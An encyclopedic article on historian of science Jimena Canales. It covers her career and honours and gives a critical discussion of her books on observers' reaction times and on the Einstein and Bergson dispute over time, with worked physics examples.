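# Jimena Canales, historian of science: her career and main books

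## Training, university posts and honours

Jimena Canales, born in Mexico City in 1973, is a Mexican-American historian of science who writes about the physical sciences of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. She first trained in engineering physics. She taught at Harvard University and held the Thomas M. Siebel Chair in the History of Science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign from 2013 to 2017. Her main books are *A Tenth of a Second* (2009), on the limits of human observers; *The Physicist and the Philosopher* (2015), on Albert Einstein's quarrel with the philosopher Henri Bergson about time; and *Bedeviled* (2020), on the imaginary demons that scientists use in their reasoning.

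A historian of science studies how people came to know what textbooks now teach, including who measured what, with which instruments, and for whose purposes. An endowed chair is a professorship funded by the income from a donor's gift. The University of Illinois reserves the title for posts backed by at least $2 million, according to The Daily Illini's *4 faculty members selected for endowed chairs* (2018). In The Pantagraph, its provost, John Coleman, called such a chair one of the university's highest faculty honours.

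### From engineering physics to the problem of the observer

Canales earned a bachelor's degree in engineering physics from the Tecnológico de Monterrey, in Mexico, in 1995. The next year she began studying the history of science at Harvard, where she completed a master's degree and then a doctorate in 2003.

Two recent events had unsettled the Harvard department when she arrived. She recalled them in a speech at Illinois on 24 October 2014, printed in the history department newsletter that opens with Koenker's *Letter from the Chair* (2015). One was the death of Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had attacked the picture of science given in textbooks. The other was a hoax by the physicist Alan Sokal, who had sent the cultural studies journal *Social Text* an article full of deliberate nonsense to test whether the editors would publish it if it sounded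 good and flattered their ideological preconceptions. They did, and Sokal then revealed the hoax.

Sokal was attacking a style of writing in the humanities that denied objective realities. Canales took the criticism seriously. She told her audience that she saw the affair as a challenge, and that people should acknowledge and celebrate the objective quality of scientific knowledge without accepting the authority of every scientist. She wanted to be free to keep asking questions after accepting the evidence. As an example, she asked why the metre appeared as a standard length around the time of Napoleon and not earlier. She answered that the rising nation states needed uniform measures of land and people to tax, to control populations and to wage war.

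The metre is an easy case for her side, though, because a unit of length is a convention and nobody doubts that people chose it. A law of physics is harder, because the history of how someone arrived at it doesn't settle whether it is true. Sokal and his opponents had argued about cases of that kind.

Canales's dissertation, *Sensational Differences* (2003), dealt with the moment at which a scientist looks at an event and writes down a number. She examined why nineteenth-century observers of the same thing recorded different results. Their perceptions of colour, intensity, length and angle varied from one person to the next, and the effect was dramatic when the thing they were watching moved.

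Two trained astronomers may time a star as it crosses a wire in the telescope, and one may always record the crossing three tenths of a second later than the other. Astronomers call this steady difference the personal equation. Averaging many observations largely cancels random errors, because they fall on both sides of the true value, but it does not remove a steady difference. Nobody can tell from the records which astronomer is right, or whether either is, and a third astronomer could not settle the matter because they would have a delay too.

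Canales argued that the well-known fallibility of the senses could no longer explain away the differences between astronomers' measurements, because those differences seemed to lie at the source of knowledge. If a measurement depends partly on the astronomer who takes it, science needs a way to separate the astronomer's influence from the star's properties.

In her account, the problem became critical in France during the Second Empire, the reign of Napoleon III from 1852 to 1870. The account ends with the cinematographic method, which some astronomers, other scientists and amateurs hoped would solve the problem. The first part of the dissertation is mostly about astronomers and physicists. The second is about the human sciences, which studied the reacting body itself, and the third is about instruments and imaging techniques for removing the individual from the result.

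Canales also introduced a concept she called the "frameline" (in film, the thin bar between one picture and the next). She used it to connect theories of perception and reaction with the boundaries between science and culture, between the exact and the human sciences, and between instruments and people. This is the more ambitious and more speculative half of the project. Anyone can check the observatory's books for a gap of a fraction of a second between two astronomers. Showing that such gaps helped to draw the borders between whole disciplines requires evidence of what people went on to argue because of them. She came back to this material in her first book.

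### Harvard, Weimar and Illinois

By 2004 Canales was an assistant professor in Harvard's history of science department, and she later became an associate professor. The date of that promotion is uncertain, though some accounts put it in 2013, the year she left. When the Illinois history department introduced her to alumni, in the newsletter that opens with Koenker's *Letter from the Chair* (2014), it listed both Harvard ranks but dated neither, so 2013 is best read as the latest possible date.

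In 2012 Canales was a senior fellow at the Internationales Kolleg für Kulturtechnikforschung und Medienphilosophie (IKKM) in Weimar. The institute studied media philosophy and "cultural techniques", a German term for practices such as writing, counting and measuring. This fit well with her earlier writing on how clocks and cameras affect observation. She also taught at the Princeton-Weimar Summer School for Media Studies that year and later joined the institute's scientific advisory board, according to her biography at the American Council of Learned Societies.

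Canales joined the University of Illinois as professor and Siebel Chair in 2013, and the university held her formal investiture in October 2014. Thomas Siebel, an Illinois graduate who founded the software company Siebel Systems, had endowed the chair with $2 million, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Lillian Hoddeson named to History of Science Chair at Illinois*. The only previous holder was Lillian Hoddeson, who had a doctorate in physics and had written histories of the transistor and of the building of the atomic bomb.

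She used the occasion to explain what she thought the history of science was for. She argued that what counts as science should itself be examined, and drew her examples from the Illinois campus. She asked whether making every street kerb passable for a wheelchair was a discovery or an invention, and whether the university's 1952 computer was a work of science, a work of engineering or the product of shrewd manoeuvring by administrators. The answers matter because they decide which knowledge gets the standing of science. Canales was also firm that "in science, might does not make right", a principle she admired and wished to protect.

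Canales used part of the speech to plead for resources. Far more people do science than think about it, she said, and the difference in funding between the two "makes no sense". This argument was thin. A particle accelerator costs more than an archive, so a funding gap does not by itself show that anyone undervalues the archive. Her point about public debate was better. Discussion of health, justice or the economy often stops once someone cites a scientific finding, and she thought historians should begin there, by asking how the finding came about and what else people might have asked.

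By the autumn of 2017 Illinois was looking for her successor, and it invited applications by 10 November for a tenured full professorship in any subfield (*Job Opportunity*, Columbia University). David Sepkoski took up the chair in 2018 (Bursztynsky, *A new face in history*, 2018). He had recently completed a book on scientific theories of extinction, so the post passed from the history of physics to the history of biology.

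### Her present role

Where Canales works now is harder to establish, because the organisations that publish her biography disagree. Several place her at Illinois after she gave up the chair. Edge's *Jimena Canales*, a contributor profile on a website of essays about science, describes her as a writer and a faculty member at the university's Graduate College. *Jimena Canales*, her author page at the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas, gives the same affiliation. Long Now Boston's *Jimena Canales* also lists her on the Illinois faculty. None of these profiles is dated, but the Engelsberg Ideas page must be from 2021 or later because it lists *Simply Einstein*, her book of that year.

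ACLS, a federation of 86 scholarly organisations on whose board she sits, has newer entries, but they conflict. In May 2025 ACLS gave her affiliation as Harvard. Six months later, in its *Board Executive Committee* list, ACLS listed her as an "Independent Scholar" on all three of her committees. By June 2026 it had changed two of those entries to Harvard but not the third, and in July 2026 her ACLS biography still listed Harvard. A move from independent work to a Harvard post during the winter would explain the later entries, but not the one from May 2025.

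ACLS lists Canales's affiliation as Harvard but gives no rank or department, which could mean anything from a salaried professorship to visiting status. Boston University's *Jimena Canales* page gives an address in Harvard's history of science department, but the entry is undated and could equally refer to her earlier job there. She is most safely described as a scholar and writer with some tie to Harvard whose exact position is unconfirmed. Her Illinois affiliation has probably lapsed.

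Canales was on the ACLS board by September 2022, when ACLS (2022) noted her appearance in a feature on scientific demons. In 2023 the festival HowTheLightGetsIn billed her as the board's Vice-President. ACLS's 2026 list of directors gives her title as Vice Chair, evidently the same office under another name, with a term that ends in 2028. She served on the executive, advancement and investment committees in both 2025 and 2026, and this is her most recent work with a firm date.

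### Honours

ACLS supported Canales's research long before she helped to run the organization. According to Koenker's 2014 newsletter, she held its Charles A. Ryskamp fellowship, which gives scholars time to write, in 2013 while finishing her book on Einstein and Bergson.

The International Union of the History and Philosophy of Science gave Canales its Prize for Young Scholars in 2005. She had finished her doctorate in 2003 and did not publish a book until 2009, so the prize must have recognised her dissertation or early articles. In 2022 she won the Cosmos Prize, an Italian award for science popularisation, for *L'ombra del diavolo*, the Italian translation of *Bedeviled*. Fellow historians judged her early work as research, while the Cosmos jury honoured the book for bringing science to general readers, so the later award does not indicate how sound the book's historical claims are.

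Some lists of her honours include a 2008 "Bevington Prize" from the University of Chicago Press. The press publishes a list of "Books Supported by the Bevington Fund", and it published *A Tenth of a Second* in 2009. This suggests that the award was a subsidy towards publication costs rather than a prize.

### Magazines, museums and artists

Canales has published in specialist journals, among them *Isis* and the *British Journal for the History of Science*, and she writes regularly for general readers. Her essays have appeared in *The New Yorker*, *The Atlantic*, *WIRED*, *Nautilus*, *Artforum* and *Aperture*. At the start of 2015, she predicted in *WIRED* that anyone who wants to act on the future will have to begin by changing the past. In 2017 she wrote in *The Atlantic* about the publicity campaign that shaped the story of the atomic bomb's origins, and in 2018 she wrote for the American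 broadcaster NPR about buttons and touchscreens.

In her 2014 speech, Canales defended the objectivity of scientific knowledge and objected only to treating a scientific result as the end of discussion. The speech is more careful than the publicity for this side of her work, and a better guide to her position. The publicity can make her sound more hostile to science than she is. The organisers of HowTheLightGetsIn, for example, presented her as challenging science's authority to pronounce on reality by itself, from "a feminist and humanistic standpoint".

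Her work with art institutions grows out of the same interest in instruments and images. She has presented her work at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, the Serpentine Gallery in London, the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art and the 11th Shanghai Biennale. In 2014, according to Koenker's 2015 newsletter, she wrote for *Artforum* on Eliot Porter and the origins of colour photography, spoke at a Paris conference about the history of time travel machines, and contributed the essay "Operational Art" to a volume on the filmmaker Harun Farocki and the artist Trevor Paglen. Farocki used the phrase "operational images" for pictures made as part of a technical process and not for the pleasure of looking, such as the view from a camera in the nose of a missile. The nineteenth-century astronomers in her dissertation had similarly wanted photography and film to record the event without the influence of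 an observer's habits. She later discussed these questions with Paglen in a public conversation at the Institute of Contemporary Art in Boston.

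## A Tenth of a Second: reaction time and the reliability of observers

Canales's first book grew out of her dissertation and follows the tenth of a second through astronomy, psychology, photography and physics, from about 1800 to the 1920s. She argues that this interval was roughly a limit of the human observer, and that scientists' attempts to remove this limit from their results reshaped several sciences. Her boldest claim is that scientists partly drew the line between science and the rest of culture while doing this work. The historical cases support some of these claims much better than others.

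### The assistant at Greenwich

In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for timing stars about eight tenths of a second later than Maskelyne did. Both men used the eye-and-ear method, in which the observer watched a star drift across a wire in the telescope, listened to a clock beating seconds, and estimated the tenth of a second at which the star crossed. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel reported this kind of steady difference, known as the personal equation, in 1823. Hoffmann found in *Constant differences* (2007) that Bessel never used that phrase himself.

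Canales traces the standard version of the story to the French psychologist Théodule Ribot. People who told it emphasized the injustice done to the assistant, Kinnebrook, which suited the ideals of the French Revolution and complaints about authoritarian scientists. The story was also useful to psychologists, who could present themselves as having finally explained Kinnebrook's error in their laboratories.

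Edwin Boring told the best-known version of the story in his 1929 history of experimental psychology, where he held that the problem was fundamentally psychological. The historian Simon Schaffer challenged the idea that psychologists had rescued astronomy, arguing that most astronomers handled the problem with their own methods. In *Exit the frog, enter the human* (2001), Canales objected that both men had separated the two fields too much.

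### What a tenth of a second is worth

Suppose one astronomer presses a key 0.3 seconds after a star crosses the wire, and a colleague presses it after 0.2 seconds. Those delays are their reaction times, and the difference of 0.1 seconds is the personal equation between them. If both slow down by the same amount as they tire, their reaction times grow but the personal equation stays the same. The eye-and-ear method uses no key, so the difference between observers comes partly from the difficulty of matching something seen to something heard.

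The sky appears to turn by about 15 arcseconds each second (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a timing error of a tenth of a second misplaces a star near the celestial equator by about 1.5 arcseconds. Timing errors also affected measurements of longitude, because astronomers found the difference in longitude between two places by comparing their local star times by telegraph. An error of 1.5 arcseconds in longitude is about 46 metres at the Earth's equator and about 32 metres at the latitude of Switzerland.

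In the early 1860s Adolph Hirsch, director of the Neuchâtel observatory, worked with Émile Plantamour of Geneva to measure the longitude between their observatories. Their average error was 0.097 seconds. Averaging 100 observations would cut independent random errors of that size to about a hundredth of a second, but it would not reduce the personal equation.

The traditional remedy was for the two observers to change places. Let L be the true difference in local time, and let a and b be the two astronomers' delays. The first session gives L + (a − b), the second gives L + (b − a), and the average of the two is L. Edwin Dunkin and Hervé Faye had swapped places like this between Greenwich and Paris. But the delays cancel only if a − b is the same in both sessions, and Hirsch and Plantamour found that theirs changed.

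### Astronomers measure themselves

Hirsch began timing people's responses in 1861, using a chronoscope fast enough to measure the speed of a bullet. He divided the delay into three parts: the time the signal took to reach the brain, the time the brain took to turn it into a decision, and the time the command took to reach the muscles. To isolate the first part, he applied a stimulus to a colleague's hand and then to the colleague's foot. The response to the foot stimulus took nearly twice as long. Hirsch attributed most of the difference to the longer nerve path, and he divided the extra length by the extra time to get a signal speed of 34 metres per second. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had obtained about 55 in humans, according to the summary Hirsch had read, and 32 in frogs.

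Hirsch then tested observers on an artificial star that crossed the wires of a telescope. Their delays varied with their condition, including how tired they were. In Paris the astronomer Charles Wolf built an almost identical machine but came to think that training could make an observer's delay constant, so that anyone could then subtract it. Hirsch replied that astronomers needed rest more than discipline, though he later conceded that practice made them steadier. He judged observers as he judged clocks, by constancy rather than speed. An astronomer who is always 0.3 seconds late is more useful than one whose delay varies between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds.

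The Viennese physiologist Sigmund Exner coined the term "reaction time" in 1873. One of his subjects drank two bottles of wine and thought he was getting better at timing stars, but his reaction time was rising sharply. Exner had unknowingly repeated much of Hirsch's work, and he apologised when he finally received it. The episode is good evidence for Canales's claim that astronomy and the human sciences developed the study of reaction time together. But Hirsch's observatory at Neuchâtel was small and founded to supply watchmakers with the time, and he was unusually willing to do physiology. Schaffer's account may still fit the larger observatories.

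Some scientists doubted that reaction-time experiments measured anything definite. The results changed with attention, practice, age and fatigue, and Adolphe-Moïse Bloch, at the natural history museum in Paris, spent years finding faults in the experiments. According to Stadler's (2012) review of *A Tenth of a Second* in the journal *Aestimatio*, Canales explains that Bloch lost because the psychologists had changed what counted as an experiment, so that a person could be one component in a system of keys, wires and recording devices.

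### Venus in front of the sun

Venus crossed the face of the sun in 1874 and again in 1882. Astronomers wanted to use these transits to find the solar parallax, the angle the Earth's radius would cover as seen from the sun, which gives the distance from the Earth to the sun. Observations from 1769 had led most of them to accept 8.57 arcseconds, but newer methods pointed to about 8.86. The first value puts the sun about 153.5 million kilometres away and the second about 148.5 million.

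In the eighteenth century, Edmond Halley had proposed that observers at distant stations time Venus's apparent contact with the sun's edge, so that astronomers could use the differences to calculate the sun's distance. But a dark band called the "black drop" seemed to join the planet to the edge just when observers had to record the time. In 1769, even people standing side by side with the same instruments had disagreed about when contact occurred.

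Wolf and his colleague Charles André rehearsed the transit of Venus in Paris, as Canales recounts in *Photogenic Venus* (2002). André operated lamps and screens in the Senate library to imitate Venus and the sun, while Wolf watched through a telescope 1,300 metres away and pressed a telegraph key when he saw them touch. They could then compare his time with the real one. The black drop disappeared when they used a good lens and aimed it properly, so they attributed it to the telescopes. But observers still recorded different times.

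Faye wanted to replace the observer's eye and brain with a photographic plate. His ally Jules Janssen designed a "photographic revolver", which took a series of pictures on one plate at intervals of about a second. The French transit commission preferred ordinary daguerreotypes, whose metal plates would not bend or shrink, but Janssen still took his revolver to Japan in 1874.

The photographs varied too, and nobody could properly compare them because countries had used different instruments and chemical processes. The size of an image depended on the exposure time, the brightness of the light and the aperture, and bright areas spread on the plate much as they do in the eye. Measuring the almost 800 French photographs required several people working at several machines. Two of the physicists involved, Armand Fizeau and Alfred Cornu, concluded that the personal equation had returned, because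 the people measuring the plates also differed.

At an international conference in 1881, the Berlin astronomer Wilhelm Foerster said the probable error of photography was five times that of direct measurement. Some photographs showed Venus as a pentagon. For 1882, the French planned direct observations at eight stations and photography at only two, and they asked observers to add drawings to their notes.

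In *Jimena Canales' "A Tenth of a Second"* (2010), a short summary of the book, Canales wrote that the astronomers' timings in the Paris rehearsal differed by close to a tenth of a second. That interval explains little of what went wrong in 1874. A camera taking one picture a second cannot by itself show a difference of a tenth, and the commission's instructions called for a photograph only every ten seconds at the critical moments. The harder problems were deciding what counted as contact and making the plates comparable. Canales used a broader term in her 2002 article, "individual differences", which better describes what went wrong.

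### From the revolver to the cinema

In 1882 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey turned Janssen's revolver into a photographic gun and used it to record birds in flight. He arranged the pictures on a spinning disc so that the birds seemed to move. The Lumière brothers later developed this kind of instrument into the cinematographic camera, and Janssen appeared in one of the first films shown in public, in 1895.

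This history is Canales's main evidence that scientists decided what counted as science as they worked on the problem of the observer. Marey objected when makers of popular entertainment separated the projector from the camera. In the early twentieth century, after the film camera had come to be used for amusement, astronomers stopped using it and turned down free film from the Pathé company.

Her own material complicates the claim. The 1881 conference turned against photography because the measurements were poor, and cinema did not yet exist. Janssen gained from his public fame. The government paid his debts from the expedition and made him director of a new observatory at Meudon, although the commission disapproved of his methods. Photography returned to astronomy within a few years, when Janssen campaigned for a photographic catalogue of the stars. The project's first leader was Ernest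 Mouchez, who had opposed photography in 1881. Cinema's reputation may have kept it out of the observatory, but photography's place there depended more on what it was used to measure.

Canales continued this research in several articles listed in IsisCB, a history of science bibliography. They include "A Number of Scenes in a Badly Cut Film" (2010), on observation in the age of the strobe light; "Desired Machines" (2011), on cinema; and "Dead and Alive" (2015), on films made through microscopes.

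### The speed of light

Physicists offered a way to find the sun's distance without sending anyone to watch Venus. Cornu timed light on a round trip between the École Polytechnique and a hill 10,310 metres away, and obtained a speed of 298,500 kilometres per second. Astronomers already knew from aberration, the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars, that the Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. That gives the Earth a speed of 29.85 kilometres per second, so it covers about 942 million kilometres in a year. Dividing by 2π gives a distance from the sun of about 150 million kilometres.

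Measuring the speed of light cost far less than the Venus expeditions. The French government granted 300,000 francs for the expeditions and later had to add more, while Albert Michelson, who studied with Cornu, spent ten dollars on equipment for his own measurement. Michelson went on to test whether light's speed was affected by the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light. That experiment later became central to debates about relativity. Canales argues that historians of physics had overlooked how much this research owed to the quarrel over Venus.

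The link is real, since Cornu sought money by arguing that his result would give the solar parallax. But Léon Foucault had measured the speed of light in 1862, and Cornu presented his first results before the 1874 transit. The failure of the expeditions raised the standing of a method that physicists already had. The laboratory did not replace the observatory either, because the figure of one ten-thousandth came from watching stars. The argument over the sun's distance died down only in the 1930s, after astronomers observed the asteroid Eros.

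### What reviewers made of the book

Historians received the book warmly. Jimena Canales' *Praise for A Tenth of a Second*, a page on her own website, quotes only favourable passages, but they come from serious journals. Chris Otter, in *Victorian Studies*, praised her careful treatment of the debates over very short times, and Theodore Arabatzis, in *Isis*, called the book "wide-ranging and thoroughly researched".

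Stadler also admired the book, but he found the tenth of a second "under theorized" and thought Canales came close to treating it as a cause of events. He complained of an "occasional feel of montage", because she never fully explains why reaction time mattered in so many places at once. He would have liked more about factories, street lighting and the workers whose reactions efficiency experts measured.

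Stadler's first objection is the most damaging, because "a tenth of a second" covers several different quantities. One is the minimum time that Helmholtz thought the brain needed to issue a command. Another is the gap below which separate flashes of light merge into one. A third is the disagreement between two observers, which for Maskelyne and Kinnebrook was eight tenths of a second. These are all short times involving the nervous system, but a change in one need not change the others. Readers can easily draw a stronger thesis from the book than the evidence allows. Rao's enthusiastic newsletter essay *one tenth of a second*, for example, summarises the book as showing that the failure to come to terms with this limit "gave birth to modernity".

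Canales also criticises the standard history of the personal equation but does not replace it with an equally detailed general history. Her article on Hirsch provides part of one, but it covers only one astronomer and his opponents.

The book also has a philosophical gap. Canales calls the tenth of a second a "perceptual moment", yet she mentions the American psychologist William James only briefly and does not discuss his "specious present", the stretch of time that a person feels as now. James thought it lasted at least a few seconds. If he was right, a tenth of a second limits how finely people can time an event but is far shorter than the present they experience. That distinction matters for the last chapter, where Canales turns to Bergson and Einstein.

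## The Physicist and the Philosopher: Einstein and Bergson on time

Canales's second main book, *The Physicist and the Philosopher* (2015), is about a short exchange between Albert Einstein and Henri Bergson in Paris in 1922, and the long argument that followed. The usual story was that Bergson had misunderstood relativity and lost the argument. In a 2015 interview with the University of Illinois, Canales said she had tried to treat both men even-handedly but also wanted to rehabilitate Bergson.

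Bergson was 62 and probably the best-known philosopher alive. Wealthy Parisians sent servants to his lectures to save them seats. Einstein was 43 and had been famous since 1919, when astronomers observing an eclipse confirmed his prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight.

### Paris, 6 April 1922

The physicist Paul Langevin had invited Einstein to lecture at the Collège de France. French and German scientists were barely cooperating after the First World War, and Einstein declined at first but changed his mind when the German foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, urged him to go. During the visit, the Société française de philosophie held a discussion with him. Bergson already had a book on relativity in press, but he said he had come only to listen, and he spoke because the society pressed him to. In her chapter for Dolev and Roubach's *Cosmological and Psychological Time* (2016),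 Canales writes that Bergson talked for about half an hour and Einstein answered in less than a minute.

Bergson began with duration, the continuous and undivided flow of a person's inner life. People feel their own duration, extend it to the things around them, and imagine other minds doing the same across the universe, until they arrive at a single time for everything. According to the transcript in *Remarks on the Theory of Relativity*, Bergson (1922) called this universal time "a mere hypothesis", but thought it well founded and compatible with Einstein's theory.

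Bergson accepted relativity's account of clock time, which is the time that synchronised clocks show. To synchronise two distant clocks, one operator sends a light signal to the other and gets it straight back, and they assume that the signal took equally long each way. Two distant events are then simultaneous if the clocks beside them show the same reading. An observer moving past sees one clock moving away from the signal and the other moving toward it. This observer therefore rejects the assumption and says the events happened at different times.

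Bergson argued that synchronisation only relates one clock to another, so someone still has to match each clock to the event beside it. A person does this by seeing both in one glance, much as a trained ear hears an orchestra as one sound and can still pick out the instruments. Without that kind of simultaneity, he said, nobody would buy a clock. He also imagined intelligent microbes, to whom the gap between an event and the clock "beside" it would look enormous. They would declare themselves more Einsteinian than Einstein and demand tiny synchronised clocks of their own.

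A physicist can reply that the error in calling a nearby clock "beside" an event is small and calculable. If two events one metre apart are simultaneous in a room, an observer moving along the line between them at 0.8 of the speed of light would measure them as about four billionths of a second apart. The microbes would need better clocks, not a different theory. This reply doesn't address Bergson's other claim, that a measurement means nothing until somebody reads it.

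Einstein agreed that people begin with the simultaneity of their perceptions. Light travels so fast that they could treat events they perceived together as simultaneous without running into contradictions, but he argued that nothing in consciousness justified this step. He concluded that there was a psychological time and a physicist's time, but "no time of the philosopher".

The psychologist Henri Piéron then brought up the astronomers' personal equation. He had found that a weak flash could come a few hundredths of a second before a strong one and still seem to come after it. Bergson agreed that such judgements were imprecise, but pointed out that Piéron needed them to read his own instruments.

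Einstein and Bergson disagreed that evening about whether physics had left any question about time for philosophy to answer, and whether the theory of relativity was compatible with a single universal time. They did not dispute the equations or the relativity of distant simultaneity. *Time as Form*, a study of the dispute, treats subjective time as a side issue and locates the quarrel in distant simultaneity.

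### Ten years or six

Part of the disagreement, which emerged in Bergson's book, was testable. Suppose a traveller flies to a star 4 light-years away and straight back at 0.8 of the speed of light, while a twin stays on Earth. The 8-light-year round trip takes 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 years by Earth's clocks. In relativity, the time on the traveller's clock is the Earth time multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the traveller's speed and c is the speed of light. Here the factor is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the traveller's clock records 6 years. This slowing of a moving clock is called time dilation.

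The case looks paradoxical because, during steady flight, either twin can count as being at rest, and each calculates that the other's clock runs slow. Langevin, who made the puzzle famous at a congress in Bologna in 1911, suggested imagining the twins in contact by light or radio. Suppose each twin sends one signal a year. While they are moving apart, a signal arrives every three years, and while they are approaching, three arrive each year. The traveller spends three years on each leg and receives ten signals, one on the way out and nine on the way back. The traveller turns back in year 5 by Earth's clock, but the light takes four years to arrive, so the twin on Earth sees the turn in year 9. That twin receives six signals, three in the first nine years and three in the last. The twins' situations are not symmetrical, and both counts agree with the clocks when they meet.

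In *Durée et simultanéité* (*Duration and Simultaneity*), Bergson (1922) used Langevin's more extreme journey, in which a projectile flies slower than light by only one part in 20,000. According to relativity, its passenger, Paul, lives through 2 years while Peter lives through 200 on Earth. Bergson held that a time is real only if someone lives it or could live it. Peter does not live the slow time that he assigns to Paul. Paul doesn't either, because he treats the projectile as at rest and finds nothing slow inside it. The 2 years are therefore a figure in Peter's calculations. Bergson added that since motion is reciprocal, the two men are interchangeable and will have "lived the same duration and aged alike". By that reasoning, the twins in the simpler example would both be ten years older.

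Bergson compared time dilation to perspective. A painter draws the man beside him at full size and a distant man as a dwarf. A second painter, standing next to the distant man, does the reverse, but neither man has shrunk. The comparison works for two travellers who pass each other only once. It fails for the twins, because a difference due to perspective disappears when people stand side by side, while the twins' clocks still differ by four years when they reunite.

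It is a mistake to treat Paul, who travels in the projectile, as interchangeable with the man who stays on Earth. Vinck notes in *Revisiting the Einstein-Bergson debate* (2026) that Bergson had considered the turn. Bergson argued that acceleration is reciprocal too, since Paul can say that the Earth turned round. But only Paul feels a force when the projectile reverses. That force need not be what makes him age less, because the difference follows from the whole route. If the trip takes 10 years on Earth and covers 8 light-years in total, Paul ages √(10² − 8²) = 6 years.

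Later experiments went against Bergson. In an experiment published in 1972, Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world and compared them with clocks on the ground. The eastbound clocks lost 59 billionths of a second and the westbound clocks gained 273. Canales cites this as a confirmation of special relativity, but part of each difference came from weaker gravity at altitude, so the experiment also tested general relativity. She also cites muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, which decay more slowly when they move close to the speed of light. Muons bear directly on Bergson's argument because their decay slows even though they are not instruments that anyone reads, so time dilation is not confined to an observer's measurements.

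### Did Bergson deny time dilation?

Canales first argues that critics misread Bergson. In *Einstein, Bergson, and the Experiment that Failed* (2005), she writes that his statement about the returning clock applied only to motion that was "straight and uniform", with the twins in identical situations, and that he accepted a difference in every other case. She quotes a 1923 appendix in which he complained about readers who thought he denied that clocks slow down. In her later chapter, she adds that he capitalized "Time" to distinguish his concept from the physicists'.

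Canales's quotations support Bergson less than she suggests. In the appendix he called the slowing of clocks "as real as the shrinkage of objects in terms of distance", but in the main text of the book that shrinkage is his standard example of a change that does not really happen to the object. His projectile also meets a star and comes back, so the case he chose already included motion that was not straight and uniform. In his foreword to the 1923 edition, he says that, where Time is concerned, a system in any motion whatever is no different from one moving uniformly. Canales translates this only as "a system in motion", omitting *quelconque* ("any"), the word that rules out an exception for acceleration.

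Canales also points out that leading physicists shared some of Bergson's reservations. Hendrik Lorentz, whose equations Einstein used, and Henri Poincaré never accepted essential parts of Einstein's interpretation. Lorentz preferred to keep the ether. But Lorentz's equations give the traveller the same 6 years as Einstein's, so preferring his interpretation would not have made Bergson's answer correct.

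Einstein's remarks about Bergson changed. He read Bergson's book on the ship to Japan in October 1922 and wrote in his diary that Bergson seemed to grasp the substance of relativity and did not oppose it. In 1924 he told André Metz, an army officer who was attacking Bergson in print, that the error was "of a purely physical nature", and Metz published the letter. Canales treats this contrast as a sign that Einstein led a campaign to discredit the philosopher. But Einstein may have changed his mind, because the diary records his first impression and Bergson had since published three appendices defending his answer. Einstein also made a precise objection, that Bergson had forgotten that when two events affect the same being, their simultaneity is absolute. This applies to the twins' reunion, where the two clocks are side by side and everyone must agree on what they show. Bergson had defended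 this kind of simultaneity in Paris.

In *Time doesn't belong to physics*, a later interview with the Institute of Art and Ideas, Canales conceded that anyone who reads Bergson's book as physics can certainly claim that it contains a mistake. She replied that he meant it as philosophy. That defense works for his account of how people use clocks, but not for the question of how much someone has aged during a trip, which physics and biology can answer.

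Recent writers have tried to separate Bergson's error from the rest of his thought. Savitt (2020), in *What Bergson Should Have Said to Einstein*, argues that Bergson was wrong about the twins but could have taken a better position. Bergson believed that time is succession, and events succeed one another along each twin's worldline, the twin's path through space and time. He could therefore have said that one twin really lives ten years and the other six. This would have let him keep his idea of duration while giving up a single universal time.

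Vinck keeps a version of the single time by arguing that each observer lives through one flow of time, and that anyone who thinks of two flows together must do so from within a third. On this view, Bergson was right that nobody directly experiences time dilation, because the traveller's thoughts slow down along with the clock. This is a reasonable defence of duration, but it no longer implies Bergson's claim that Peter and Paul have aged alike.

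In *The Blind Spot* (2024), the physicists Adam Frank and Marcello Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson accept that Bergson made a mistake about the twin paradox, but defend his view that measured time depends on lived experience. Physics World's *Confused by the twin paradox* presents the case as an example of how easily physicists and philosophers misunderstand each other.

### The Nobel Prize

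In 1922, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for his services to theoretical physics, especially for the law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of metal. Canales also claims that Bergson helped keep relativity out of the citation.

Her evidence is the presentation speech of 10 December 1922. Svante Arrhenius, who chaired the physics committee, said that relativity "pertains to epistemology", the theory of knowledge, and that it was no secret that "the famous philosopher Bergson in Paris" had challenged it. Canales was right to draw attention to such striking remarks in a speech honouring a physicist.

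Canales has varied in how strongly she links Bergson to Einstein's not receiving the Nobel Prize for relativity. In her 2015 book, she writes that the reasons for passing over relativity "were directly traced to what Bergson said that day in Paris" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2015). The headline of her magazine version in Nautilus, *This philosopher helped ensure there was no Nobel for relativity*, presents him as a contributor. In her 2016 chapter, she acknowledges that the reasons were "surely varied and complex".

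The committee had its own doubts about relativity before the Paris meeting. Abraham Pais, a physicist who knew Einstein, read its reports for his biography *Subtle is the Lord* (1982). In 1921 committee member Allvar Gullstrand, a Swedish eye specialist, wrote a highly critical assessment of relativity, and the academy postponed that year's prize. The theoretical physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen had already nominated Einstein for the photoelectric effect, and did so again for 1922. Nominations closed at the end of January, more than two months before Bergson spoke. Arrhenius also told his audience that astronomers were still testing the theory's consequences. Pais did not describe Bergson as having a significant part in the decision.

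Canales can answer that the academy took its final vote in the autumn, after the Paris meeting, and that Arrhenius chose to name Bergson when he could have mentioned only the experiments. His speech shows that the philosophical dispute was useful in explaining the decision to the public, but not that it changed any votes. The grounds on which Einstein won the prize were already available. Arrhenius's phrase "in Paris" may not even refer to the meeting, since Bergson lived there and had published his book in the meantime.

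### The League of Nations committee

Bergson and Einstein also had to work together on the International Commission for Intellectual Cooperation, with Bergson as president and Einstein as a member. The League of Nations set up the commission, a forerunner of UNESCO, in 1922, hoping that if intellectuals learned to cooperate, nations might follow. Canales's third claim is that historians had wrongly treated the two men's scientific and political quarrels as separate.

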